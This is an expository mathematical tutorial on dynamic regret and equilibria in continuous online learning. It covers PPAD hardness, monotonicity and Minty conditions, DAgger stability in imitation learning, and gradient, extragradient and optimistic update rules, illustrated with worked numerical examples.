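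The average of the players' decisions can be an equilibrium even when their dynamic regret is high. In the game φ(u, v) = uv on the square [−1, 1]², the gap at (u, v) is |u| + |v|. Suppose the two players cycle through (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). Their average position is the origin, which is the equilibrium, and both have zero static regret over each full cycle. But the gap is 0.5 in every round, so over 10,000 rounds their combined dynamic regret is 5,000. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), many online learning algorithms cycle or behave chaotically even in simple zero-sum games, although their averages converge. Low dynamic regret rules out such behaviour in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

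Convergence of the last iterate is thus sufficient for sublinear regret, and convergence of the best iterate is necessary. Neither implication can be reversed for a given sequence of decisions. The tasks are still equivalent, because a learner that can compute gaps can turn any method with a converging best iterate into one with sublinear regret. The learner explores in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on by playing the method's next iterate. In all other rounds, it repeats the iterate with the smallest gap so far, and this gap tends to zero. Only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds are exploration. Over N rounds, exploration adds at most √N times the largest possible gap to the regret, which is sublinear.

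The learner doesn't need this device when the last iterate converges. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) describes a method for zero-sum games whose gap in round t is at most a constant divided by t, and adds up these gaps to get logarithmic dynamic regret.

### An equilibrium can be expensive

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best response to the situation that it has created. It never takes into account that another decision would have created a better situation. To see the effect, add 0.05x to the loss in the running example:

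f_x(x′) = ½(x′ − 0.2 − 0.5x)² + 0.05x.

The new term depends only on the query argument, so the benchmark incurs it too. The gap, the operator F and the equilibrium at 0.4 are unchanged. A learner that plays 0.4 now loses 0.02 in every round. If it played 0.2, it would lose 0.015, made up of 0.005 for missing the target and 0.01 from the new term. This is the lowest loss any constant decision can achieve.

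| Constant decision | Dynamic regret over 10,000 rounds | Total loss over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (equilibrium) | 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 (lowest loss) | 50 | 150 |

The learner with more regret has a lower loss. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues call the two kinds of decision performatively stable and performatively optimal. They also differ in the earlier biased coin example. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) relate stable points to Nash equilibria, where the decision-maker takes the current data as given, and optimal points to Stackelberg equilibria, where one player commits first and anticipates how the other will respond. The theorem applies only to stable points.

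How much worse the equilibrium is than the best choice depends on the problem. For the car with a single steering correction, the equilibrium correction of 0.385 gives an expected loss of 0.2367, and the best correction, 0.406, gives 0.2359. Few engineers would care about the difference. But in Cournot's duopoly, both firms would earn an eighth more at the cartel's output than at equilibrium.

Equilibria can also have different losses. If the loss is ½(x′ − x)² + 0.05x on [−1, 1], every decision is an equilibrium, because the target x is always the learner's own prediction. A learner that stays at 1 has a loss of 0.05 in each round, and one that stays at −1 has a loss of −0.05. Both have zero dynamic regret, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

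Aiming for an equilibrium is still practical because, like the imitating robot, the learner can test alternatives in its current situation but usually cannot predict how that situation would change. Finding the decision with the lowest loss can also be computationally hard. In strategic classification, a decision-maker publishes a rule and applicants alter their features to satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding the best rule is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a rule that cannot be improved by changing the label of any one data point is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of local search problems with no known fast general method.

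### The class PPAD

The equivalence also means that achieving low dynamic regret is as hard as computing an equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists under the conditions of the theorem, so the question is how long it takes to find one. NP-completeness, the usual measure of difficulty, concerns problems in which it is hard to tell whether a solution exists. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for certain problems that always have a solution.

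*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) defines the class PPAD through a problem called End of the Line. A network has 2^n nodes, one for each string of n bits. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated nodes. The network is described only by two short programs, which compute the next and previous nodes from any given node. The all-zeros node is the start of a line, and the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends.

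Such a node must exist. Each arrow leaves one node and enters another, so the total number of arrows out equals the total number of arrows in. The starting node has an arrow out and none in, so some other node must have an arrow in and none out. But the proof doesn't show where that node is. Following the line from the start always leads to one, but the line may pass through most of the network. With n = 100, there are about 10^30 nodes, and a computer that visited a billion of them a second could need 40 trillion years.

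PPAD contains every search problem that a polynomial-time procedure can translate into this puzzle. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if the puzzle can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for any one PPAD-complete problem would solve them all. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. One reason to doubt that one exists, according to the survey, is that the two programs can be arbitrary, and there seems to be no general way to analyse what an arbitrary program does without running it.

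Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point, and finding one approximately is a PPAD-complete problem. The search for a fixed point can be turned into a search for the end of a path. Take a continuous map from a triangle to itself and cut the triangle into many small ones. Colour each corner 1, 2 or 3 according to the direction in which the map moves it. If a small triangle has all three colours, its corners lie close together but move in conflicting directions, so the map can move them only slightly. We can search for such a triangle by treating each edge between colours 1 and 2 as a door and walking through the doors. A three-coloured triangle has one door and any other triangle with a door has two, so a walk never branches and can stop only in a three-coloured triangle or back at the outer boundary. The boundary has an odd number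 of doors, so at least one walk that starts there ends in a three-coloured triangle.

The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) use this colouring argument, known as Sperner's lemma, to show that finding approximate fixed points is in PPAD, and then show the same for finding Nash equilibria of two-player games. The restriction to approximate solutions matters because computing an exact Nash equilibrium with three or more players appears to be harder than anything in PPAD.

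### From regret to fixed points

To connect PPAD to regret, Cheng and colleagues take any continuous map T from X to itself and use the bifunction already given for fixed-point problems:

f_x(x′) = ½‖x′ − T(x)‖².

This bifunction meets the conditions of the theorem. Since T(x) lies in X, the minimum of f_x is zero and the gap is ρ(x) = ½‖x − T(x)‖². A gap of at most ½ε² therefore means that T moves x by at most ε.

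To find a fixed point of T, one can run a learning algorithm and also play the opponent, computing T(x_n) in each round. Suppose the algorithm is fast in each round and keeps its dynamic regret below d^a·N^(1−c), where d is the dimension of X and a and c are positive constants. Then at least one of the first N decisions has a gap of at most d^a/N^c, which is no more than ½ε² once N reaches (2d^a/ε²)^(1/c). For a = 1, c = ½, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 400 million rounds, which is still feasible, and the number grows only polynomially with d.

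The conclusion requires the problem to be hard at a fixed accuracy ε, because the number of rounds depends on 1/ε as well as on d. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that finding an ε-approximate fixed point on the d-dimensional cube is PPAD-hard for some constant ε. An algorithm with the regret bound above would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

Cheng and colleagues ask for sublinear regret that is polynomial in d, but the argument requires regret that is smaller than N by a factor of some positive power of N. A bound such as d·N/ln N is sublinear and polynomial in d, but it would require e^(2d/ε²) rounds.

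The problem is no harder when a loss has several minimisers and T(x) is a set. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) proves that a computational version of the fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps is also PPAD-complete.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness even for the simple loss ½‖x′ − z‖² on the cube [0, 1]^d, where z is an affine function of x. This is the running example in many dimensions, with a matrix in place of the number c. Without the cube's boundaries, finding an equilibrium would only require solving a system of linear equations, which is easy. The boundaries make the problem hard because the learner doesn't know in advance which coordinates of the equilibrium will be at 0, which at 1 and which in between. The problem is already hard when z can move slightly further than the change in x that caused it.

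### Why grid search is no contradiction

A simple method nevertheless achieves sublinear dynamic regret in every problem that the theorem covers. The learner lays a grid over X, plays each grid point once, and then stays at the one with the smallest gap. In the running example, a grid on [−1, 1] with spacing 0.1 has 21 points. Playing each of them once gives a total regret of 1.38, and the regret never grows after that because the equilibrium, 0.4, is on the grid. If the equilibrium lies between grid points, the learner can keep refining the grid in a small share of the rounds, as in the scheme that explores in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on.

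The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d. The same spacing in 10 dimensions gives 21^10 points, or about 17 trillion. The regret is sublinear in N only once N is far larger than the number of grid points, and until then the learner may lose a constant amount in nearly every round. The hardness result concerns regret that depends polynomially on d, so it does not rule out grid search.

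*Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the worst case, general methods that only evaluate the map are in many settings not fundamentally better than brute-force search, and that known lower bounds rule out such an improvement. To test whether these worst cases are fragile, the paper adds a small random affine function to the map. On the unit ball, this reduces the expected time from (1/ε)^O(d) to about log(1/ε)·2^O(d). The time then grows only logarithmically with 1/ε, but it is still exponential in the dimension d, and the paper proves that this is unavoidable.

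These lower bounds count evaluations of the map, so they hold even if someone finds a fast algorithm for PPAD. They also fit the learner's situation better, because the PPAD result concerns a solver that has the program for T, while a learner in continuous online learning does not know f and learns about f_x only by playing x. Building on a 1989 bound by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis, Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding an approximate fixed point can take a number of queries exponential in d, even if each query returns the exact minimiser of f_x. With the quadratic loss above, that minimiser is T(x), which fully determines f_x. In the worst case, the gap therefore exceeds ½ε² in each of the first exponentially many rounds, and dynamic regret grows linearly over those rounds.

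Polynomial dependence on the dimension is therefore possible only for problems with additional structure. The running example has such structure because its target moves only half as far as the decision.

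## Checking whether the equilibrium can be found

Methods that avoid the exponential running time of grid search need the operator F to satisfy an extra condition. Four conditions are in common use, each implying the next: strong monotonicity, monotonicity, pseudo-monotonicity and the Minty condition.

### Four conditions on F

F is strongly monotone if some positive μ satisfies ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for all x and y in X. The equilibrium is then unique. If x* and y* both solved the variational inequality, then ⟨F(x*), y* − x*⟩ and ⟨F(y*), x* − y*⟩ would each be at least 0. But their sum is −⟨F(x*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩, which is at most −μ‖x* − y*‖², so x* = y*.

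Strong monotonicity also makes simple gradient steps converge. Let P be the projection onto X, and let L from here on be the most that F can change per unit of distance. A step x_{n+1} = P(x_n − ηF(x_n)) leaves the equilibrium x* where it is, and projection never increases distances. Expanding the square gives

‖x_{n+1} − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖x_n − x*‖².

The factor is below 1 whenever η is below 2μ/L², so the distance shrinks geometrically. In the running example, with target 0.2 + 0.5x, both μ and L are 0.5. A step size of η = 1 multiplies the squared distance by 0.25, so each step halves the distance.

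F is monotone if the same inequality holds with μ = 0, as it does in all two-player zero-sum games. A monotone problem may have many equilibria, and simple gradient steps may fail. In the game φ(u, v) = uv, where F(x) = (v, −u), a step of size η multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the players are 64% further away after 100 steps. Other gradient methods solve every monotone problem. Cai and Zheng report that optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous gradient as a forecast of the next one, reduces the gap of the latest decision at a rate of 1/√N over N rounds. Their accelerated version achieves a rate of 1/N, the fastest possible for gradient methods.

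F is pseudo-monotone if ⟨F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 always implies ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ ≥ 0. That is, if a learner at y gains nothing by starting to move towards x, a learner at x loses nothing by starting to move towards y. For example, take X = [−1, 1] and a target of −1.5 + 2x, which gives F(x) = 1.5 − x. This F is decreasing, so it is not monotone, but it is pseudo-monotone because it is positive everywhere on X. The only equilibrium is −1, and the learner should move left from every other point.

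The Minty condition asks only that some point x* in X satisfies

⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Under the Minty condition, the direction that lowers the loss fastest from any x makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction to x*. Unlike the variational inequality, which evaluates F at the solution, the condition evaluates F everywhere else. Cheng and colleagues call such an x* a dual solution. If F is continuous, every dual solution is also an equilibrium. For any y in X and small positive t, applying the condition at x = x* + t(y − x*) and dividing by t gives ⟨F(x), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0. As t goes to zero, F(x) tends to F(x*), so ⟨F(x*), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0.

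The converse holds for pseudo-monotone problems but not in general. Let F(x) = x(x − 0.5)² on [−1, 1], which is the slope of a function with its minimum at 0 and a flat spot at 0.5. Both points are equilibria, but only 0 is a dual solution, because at x = 0.25 the slope is positive and the learner moves away from 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues show that a dual solution also exists when X is curved enough relative to the size of the gradient at the equilibrium. For a ball of radius r, a gradient of length 2rL is enough. In the example F(x) = 1.5 − x, the interval [−1, 1] is a ball of radius 1 and L = 1, so the required length is 2. The gradient at the equilibrium x = −1 is 2.5, which meets the condition.

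### Testing for monotonicity with derivatives

If F has a formula, we can use its Jacobian J(x), the matrix of its partial derivatives, to check whether F is monotone. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, F(x) − F(y) is the average of J along the segment from y to x, multiplied by w = x − y. So ⟨F(x) − F(y), w⟩ is the average of wᵀJw along the segment. Only the symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 affects wᵀJw, because wᵀJᵀw = wᵀJw.

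F is therefore monotone if S has no negative eigenvalue at any point of X, and strongly monotone with constant μ if every eigenvalue is at least μ. If X has an interior, the converse also holds. If X is flat, like the set of probability vectors, S only needs to be checked along directions that stay within X.

| Problem | J | Eigenvalues of S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot's duopoly | rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 3 | strongly monotone, μ = 1 |
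| u minimises uv, v maximises it | rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | 0 and 0 | monotone only |
| both players minimise uv | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | −1 and 1 | not monotone |

The second and third games differ only in a sign. The players' effects on each other's gradients cancel in S in the zero-sum game but add up in the other.

A learner that can observe F only at the points it plays can prove that F is not monotone by finding one pair of points with ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ < 0, but it cannot prove that F is monotone from any finite number of pairs.

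### The α-β rule

Two numbers that describe the bifunction f can replace the Jacobian. Suppose that every loss f_x is α-strongly convex in the decision argument, so ⟨∇f_x(x) − ∇f_x(y), x − y⟩ ≥ α‖x − y‖². Suppose also that, for any fixed decision argument, the gradient changes by at most β‖x − y‖ when the query argument moves from x to y. If β is 0, the learner's decisions do not affect the problem.

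Adding and subtracting ∇f_x(y) splits the change in F into two parts:

F(x) − F(y) = [∇f_x(x) − ∇f_x(y)] + [∇f_x(y) − ∇f_y(y)].

The inner product of the first bracket with x − y is at least α‖x − y‖². The second bracket has length at most β‖x − y‖, so its inner product with x − y is at least −β‖x − y‖². F is therefore strongly monotone with constant α − β when α > β.

The rule also covers a greedy learner, which always moves to the best response T(x), the minimiser of f_x. Write p = T(x) and q = T(y). Because p minimises f_x, ⟨∇f_x(p), q − p⟩ is at least 0, and strong convexity then gives ⟨∇f_x(q), q − p⟩ ≥ α‖q − p‖². Because q minimises f_y, ⟨∇f_y(q), q − p⟩ is at most 0. Subtracting it gives

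α‖q − p‖² ≤ ⟨∇f_x(q) − ∇f_y(q), q − p⟩ ≤ β‖x − y‖·‖q − p‖.

Dividing by α‖q − p‖ shows that best responses are at most β/α times as far apart as the decisions that led to them. If β < α, greedy play therefore converges geometrically to the equilibrium. If β = α, F is still monotone, but greedy play may not converge. For example, if the target is 0.2 − x, a greedy learner that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 0.2 forever.

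The rule guarantees that F is monotone, but not that Φ is. With a target of 0.2 + 0.7x, α is 1, β is 0.7 and the equilibrium is 2/3. A learner at 0 faces the target 0.2 and has a loss of 0.02. Switching to 2/3 would raise its loss against that target to 0.109. So the equilibrium decision can be worse than the current one against the current target, and a learner that only compares losses would have no reason to jump there.

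### When β is larger than α

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, as varying the coefficient c in the running example shows. The example's target is 0.2 + cx and its operator is F(x) = (1 − c)x − 0.2. For every c, α is 1 and β is |c|.

| c | F(x) | α − β | Equilibria | Greedy play from 0 | Gradient steps of 0.1 from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5x − 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | converges to 0.4 | converge to 0.4 |
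| −2 | 3x − 0.2 | −1 | 1/15 | ends up jumping between −1 and 1 | converge to 1/15 |
| 2 | −x − 0.2 | −1 | −1, −0.2 and 1 | reaches 1 | reach 1 |

With c = −2, the greedy learner plays 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6, −1, and then alternates between 1 and −1. When it plays 1, the target is −1.8 and its regret for the round is 3.6. When it plays −1, the target is 2.2 and its regret is 4.4. This averages 4 per round, so dynamic regret over 10,000 rounds is about 40,000. But F has slope 3 and is strongly monotone. A gradient step of 0.1 turns x into 0.7x + 0.02, so each step cuts the distance to the equilibrium at 1/15 by 30%. Starting from 0, the total regret of this method never exceeds 0.04.

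The target moves twice as far as the decision, but in the opposite direction. This helps, because when the learner is above the equilibrium, the target is even further below the equilibrium, and the gradient points back more strongly. Greedy play fails only because it moves all the way to the target. The proof of the rule assumes the worst case for the second bracket, because β measures only how far the gradient moves, not its direction.

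With c = 2, the target moves in the same direction as the decision, and α and β are the same as before. There are now three equilibria, at −1, −0.2 and 1. With either greedy play or gradient steps, the learner reaches 1 from any start above −0.2 and −1 from any start below it. Its loss per round is 0.72 at 1 and 0.32 at −1. It would have no loss at −0.2, but it stays there only if it starts there.

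No test that uses only α and β can separate an easy problem from one with several equilibria. Cheng and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for all problems with β above α. Any fixed-point problem with a Lipschitz map belongs to this class, so such an algorithm would also solve the PPAD-hard ones. In one dimension, however, they show that sublinear dynamic regret is possible for any α and β.

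### Searching under the Minty condition

The case c = 2 does not satisfy the Minty condition. The learner's gradient points right between −0.2 and 1, so a dual solution would have to be 1, but the gradient points left between −1 and −0.2, so a dual solution would also have to be −1.

When the condition does hold, gradient methods can find an approximate equilibrium, meaning a point x in X where ⟨F(x), x′ − x⟩ is at least −ε for every x′ in X. The number of steps they need grows polynomially with 1/ε. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm that needs only this condition and runs in time polynomial in the dimension d and in log(1/ε).

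Neither set of solutions is easy to search. A computer can easily check whether a point is an approximate equilibrium, but the equilibria may not form a convex set, as in the example with solutions at 0 and 0.5. The dual solutions do form a convex set, but checking whether a point belongs to it is coNP-complete, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. The algorithm therefore narrows down the region that contains the dual solutions and stops as soon as it finds an approximate equilibrium.

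1. Enclose X in a ball, which serves as the first ellipsoid.
2. Take the centre a of the current ellipsoid. If a lies outside X, cut the ellipsoid through a, keep the side that contains X, and go to step 5.
3. If a lies in X, minimise the linear function ⟨F(a), x⟩ over X. If a is within ε of the minimum, stop and return a.
4. Otherwise, take a gradient step to ã = P(a − F(a)/(2L)) and evaluate F there. Every dual solution x* satisfies ⟨F(ã), a − x*⟩ ≥ δ, where δ is positive and of order ε². Cut the ellipsoid through a, perpendicular to F(ã), and keep the side that contains the dual solutions.
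5. Enclose the remaining part in a new, smaller ellipsoid and return to step 2.

Each cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(5d)). The cuts in step 4 keep a distance from the dual solutions, so the ellipsoid can never become too thin in any direction, and its volume therefore has a lower limit. The algorithm must stop with an approximate equilibrium before the volume reaches that limit.

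The gradient step in step 4 is essential. In the game uv, at a = (0.5, 0), the gradient F(a) = (0, −0.5) has inner product 0 with a, so a cut perpendicular to F(a) would pass through the equilibrium at the origin. The gradient step leads to ã = (0.5, 0.25), where F(ã) = (0.25, −0.5). Its inner product with a is 0.125, so the new cut leaves the origin strictly on one side. The extragradient method, a classic first-order method for such games, also takes a gradient step and evaluates F at ã, but it then moves the decision along F(ã) instead of making a cut.

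The ellipsoid algorithm suits low-dimensional problems that need high accuracy, while gradient methods suit high-dimensional ones. By the ellipsoid algorithm's bound, reducing ε by a factor of a million adds about 138d² rounds, or 13,800 for d = 10. A gradient method whose error falls like 1/N would need a million times as many rounds. But the ellipsoid algorithm stores a d-by-d matrix, which has a trillion entries when d is a million, while a gradient method stores a few vectors. The ellipsoid algorithm also assumes exact evaluations of F.

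Deciding whether a problem satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete, even for two-player games with concave payoffs, but the algorithm can run without checking this first. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if the algorithm fails to find an approximate equilibrium, it can return a proof that no dual solution exists. The proof is a set of weighted points, which is also a weak kind of equilibrium. For c = 2, the points −1 and 1 with equal weights form such a proof. The average of F(x)(x′ − x) over them is 1 − 0.2x′, which is at least 0.8 for every x′ in X, whereas a dual solution x′ would make it zero or negative.

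The condition also holds for some problems that are far from monotone, such as minimising quasar-convex functions, which can be non-convex but always slope towards a minimum. In harmonic games, a class of games with conflicting interests, the condition holds after a change of variables, so the algorithm finds Nash equilibria there too.

### Imitation learning and the size of β

The α-β rule has been used in imitation learning to determine when DAgger, which trains each new policy on all the data so far, is certain to converge.

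The original analysis of DAgger bounded only its static regret, which guarantees little about the final policy if no single policy does well in all the states seen during training. Some of those states may not matter, because the robot reached them only through early mistakes.

In imitation learning, β is zero only if the robot's actions have no effect on the states it visits. Lee and colleagues bound β by twice the largest gradient of the training loss times the rate at which the distribution of the robot's trajectories changes with the policy. This rate can be high in a physical system. For example, suppose an error grows by a factor of 1 + θ in each time step, where θ depends on the policy. With θ = 0, an error of 1 stays at 1, but with θ = 0.1 it reaches 117 after 50 steps. Contacts, such as a foot hitting the ground, can make the distribution change abruptly with the policy, and then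 no finite β exists.

If α exceeds β, exactly one policy is optimal on its own distribution of states. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ching-An Cheng and Byron Boots that DAgger then converges, and that its gap after n iterations falls at least as fast as n^(−2(1 − β/α)). The exponent is −1.4 when β/α is 0.3 but only −0.2 when β/α is 0.9, in which case n must grow 100,000-fold to reduce the bound to a tenth of its value. For a method that takes one gradient step per iteration, Lee and colleagues' own proof required β to be less than half of α, but they later showed that β below α is enough if the steps are small.

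If β is larger than α, the policy may keep changing without settling, which roboticists call chattering. Suppose the earlier car, with its single steering correction θ, now spends 90% of its time at the edge if θ is 0.4 or less and 10% if θ is 0.6 or more, and the share falls linearly in between. With squared error, the best correction for the current data equals the share of time at the edge, so α is 2 and β is 8.

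A robot that retrains only on its latest run, starting from θ = 0.45, plays 0.7 and then alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.73 in each of those rounds. DAgger, which averages over all its data, plays 0.7, 0.4, 0.567 and 0.483 and then stays at 0.5, where the loss is 0.25. DAgger succeeds although β is four times α, because stronger correction produces data for which weaker correction is best, as in the case c = −2. In a system with many dimensions, this relationship is not guaranteed.

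Lee and colleagues proposed to prevent chattering by raising α, since the robot's designer can choose the training loss but not the dynamics. Their method, adaptive on-policy regularisation, adds a penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² to the loss and adjusts α during learning. After each run, it divides the distance the best policy moved by the distance the actual policy moved. By the contraction result, this ratio is at most β/α, so it gives a lower estimate of β/α. The method averages the ratios so far into a number r and replaces α by (1 − t)α + trα, where t is a small constant. With r = 3 and t = 0.1, α grows by 20% per update. If r is below 1, α shrinks.

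A larger penalty can guarantee convergence, but to a poor solution. In the steering example, a penalty of 4θ² raises α to 10, above β, but the robot settles at θ = 0.18. The car spends 90% of its time at the edge, and the expected loss, excluding the penalty, is 0.61. This is better than chattering between 0.1 and 0.9, but much worse than the 0.25 at θ = 0.5.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on three simulated tasks, with linear policies and no randomness. They compared DAgger with two gradient methods, one taking a single step on the latest data and the other several. The first task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Each run lasted 200 time steps, and the robot had 100 iterations to learn. They set the force of each push to 2 for an easy version and 10 for a hard one. A stronger push makes the cart's path more sensitive to the policy, which raises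 β. In the easy version, all three algorithms came close to the supervisor's performance.

For the other two tasks, a two-dimensional walker and a hopper, they made the robot's controls five times as strong and allowed 300 iterations.

| Task | Without adaptive regularisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, force 10 | DAgger and the multi-step method chatter; the one-step method is stable | DAgger and the multi-step method settle; no change for the one-step method |
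| Walker | all three chatter, and their gaps do not go to zero | average dynamic regret goes to zero, and chattering falls after about 200 iterations |
| Hopper | learning is unstable | learning is stable, but the hopper covers less distance on average |

On the cart-pole task, they repeated the hard version from 10 starting angles, and chattering fell in most of them. These results support the link between β and chattering, but the test was favourable because the authors deliberately chose settings in which the standard algorithms would fail and used linear policies with strongly convex losses, as the theory requires. A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, so the α-β rule does not directly apply to it. On the hopper, as in the steering example, dynamic regret improved but the robot did its job less well, and the authors advise monitoring both.

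## Choosing the update rule for the feedback available

A learner with the wrong update rule may circle around the equilibrium or stop short of it, even when a fast method can find it. The right rule depends mainly on what the learner observes after each round, which may be the whole loss function, the exact gradient at the decision it played, a noisy gradient, or only the loss it incurred.

### The whole loss function

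A learner that sees all of f_x can compute its minimiser T(x) and play greedily. If α exceeds β, this is the simplest good choice, because it converges geometrically and needs no step size.

If α equals β, greedy play can repeat itself forever, as it did with the target 0.2 − x. W. R. Mann's iteration from 1953 avoids this by moving only part of the way to the best response:

x_{n+1} = (1 − λ)x_n + λT(x_n), with λ between 0 and 1.

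With λ = ½, a learner that starts at 0 reaches the equilibrium, 0.1, in one round. If T rotates the plane by 90 degrees, a greedy learner cycles through the same four points forever, while a learner with λ = ½ reduces its distance from the centre to 0.71 times its previous value in each round.

The proof uses only the fact that T never increases distances when α = β. For λ = ½ and any equilibrium x*, expanding the square gives

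‖x_{n+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_n − x*‖² − ¼‖x_n − T(x_n)‖².

The learner therefore gets closer to x* in every round unless it is already at a fixed point. The squared distances ‖x_n − T(x_n)‖² sum to at most 4D² over all rounds. The distance ‖x_n − T(x_n)‖ never grows from one round to the next, so after N rounds it is at most 2D/√N. Cheng and colleagues use methods of this kind to show that α = β is still tractable.

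The gradient of the loss ½‖x′ − T(x)‖² with respect to x′, evaluated at x′ = x, is F(x) = x − T(x), so Mann's iteration is gradient descent with step size λ. This is why gradient steps of 0.1 converged with the target 0.2 − 2x, while greedy play, which is a step of 1, did not.

### The exact gradient

A learner that sees only F(x_n) can take projected gradient steps, x_{n+1} = P(x_n − ηF(x_n)), but has to choose the step size η. For a strongly monotone F, the earlier contraction factor, 1 − 2ημ + η²L², is smallest at η = μ/L², which is half the step-size limit. In the running example, μ and L are both 0.5, so the limit is 4 and the best step size is 2, which reaches the equilibrium in one round. With η = 5, a learner starting from 0 overshoots to 1, then moves to −0.5, and continues to alternate between these two points.

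A learner that knows only α and β has to take smaller steps. For gradient descent, Cheng and colleagues derive a step-size limit of 2(α − β)/(γ + β)², where γ is how fast the gradient of f_x changes with the decision argument. In the running example γ is 1, so the limit is 0.44, a ninth of the true one. It is lower because the formula has to combine the flattest F that these constants allow with the steepest.

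Their result covers mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent by measuring distance in a way that suits X. The next decision minimises η⟨F(x_n), x⟩ + B(x, x_n) over X, where B(x, y) = R(x) − R(y) − ⟨∇R(y), x − y⟩ is the Bregman divergence of a strongly convex function R. Choosing R(x) = ½‖x‖² gives projected gradient descent.

For probability vectors, the usual choice is R(x) = Σ x_i ln x_i, which gives the multiplicative weights update. This update multiplies each probability by e^(−ηg_i), where g_i is the gradient for action i, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, with gradient (1, 0) and η = 0.1, it moves (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.475, 0.525). The step-size limit shrinks as the gradient of R changes faster, and for this R the rate of change is unbounded near probability zero. The theorem therefore does not cover multiplicative weights if some probabilities may go to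 zero.

### Looking ahead

In the game φ(u, v) = uv, plain gradient steps move the players away from the equilibrium at the origin. Because F(x) = (v, −u) is x rotated by 90 degrees, each step is perpendicular to the line from the players' current point (u, v) to the origin. By Pythagoras, the step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 + η², so with η = 0.1 the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per round. On the square [−1, 1]², the players spiral outwards and end up circling at a distance of about 1 from the equilibrium.

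Extragradient, which G. M. Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step and then repeats the step from the original point, using the gradient at the trial point:

x̃ = P(x_n − ηF(x_n)), x_{n+1} = P(x_n − ηF(x̃)).

In this game, applying F twice gives F(F(x)) = −x, so F(x̃) = F(x_n) + ηx_n. The second term points directly away from the equilibrium, and subtracting it pulls the players inwards. The new point is (1 − η²)x_n − ηF(x_n), whose squared distance from the origin is

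(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴

times the old one. With η = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so each round multiplies the distance by about 0.995. After 100 rounds the players are 39% closer to the equilibrium instead of 64% further away.

From (0.5, 0), for instance, the trial step leads to (0.5, 0.05). Because v is positive there, the minimiser reduces u, and the players move from (0.5, 0) to (0.495, 0.05). The trial step lets each player react to where the other is heading, whereas a plain step would have left u at 0.5.

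An ideal version would use the gradient at the point where the step ends, x_{n+1} = x_n − ηF(x_{n+1}). In this game, this implicit step multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 + η²), which matches the extragradient factor to six decimal places at η = 0.1. The implicit step requires solving an equation in every round, while extragradient approximates the step with one extra gradient. The approximation is poor for large η, and at η = 1 extragradient does not reduce the distance.

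Looking ahead also helps when F is only just strongly monotone. For example, adding a small penalty on each player's own action gives F(x) = (0.01u + v, −u + 0.01v), with μ = 0.01 and L about 1. Plain gradient steps then converge only if the step size is below 0.02, and even with the best step size they take 46,000 rounds to cut the distance to the equilibrium to a tenth. Extragradient with η = 0.5 takes 21 rounds.

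### Reusing the last gradient

Extragradient needs two gradients per update. In a repeated game the players observe gradients only at decisions they actually play, so each trial step uses up a round. The optimistic gradient method, which goes back to L. D. Popov in 1980, replaces the trial gradient with the one from the previous round. It keeps a base point w_n besides the decision x_n:

x_n = P(w_n − ηF(x_{n−1})), w_{n+1} = P(w_n − ηF(x_n)).

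The learner plays only x_n. The first formula predicts that the coming gradient will equal the last one, and the second moves the base point using the gradient that the learner then observes. Away from the boundary of X, the two formulas combine into

x_{n+1} = x_n − ηF(x_n) − η[F(x_n) − F(x_{n−1})].

The first two terms are ordinary gradient descent. The last term extrapolates the latest change in the gradient, which is the difference in the bracket. On uv with η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by a factor of 0.9949 per round, slightly faster than with extragradient and with half as many gradient evaluations. However, the step size limit is lower, 0.577 instead of 1.

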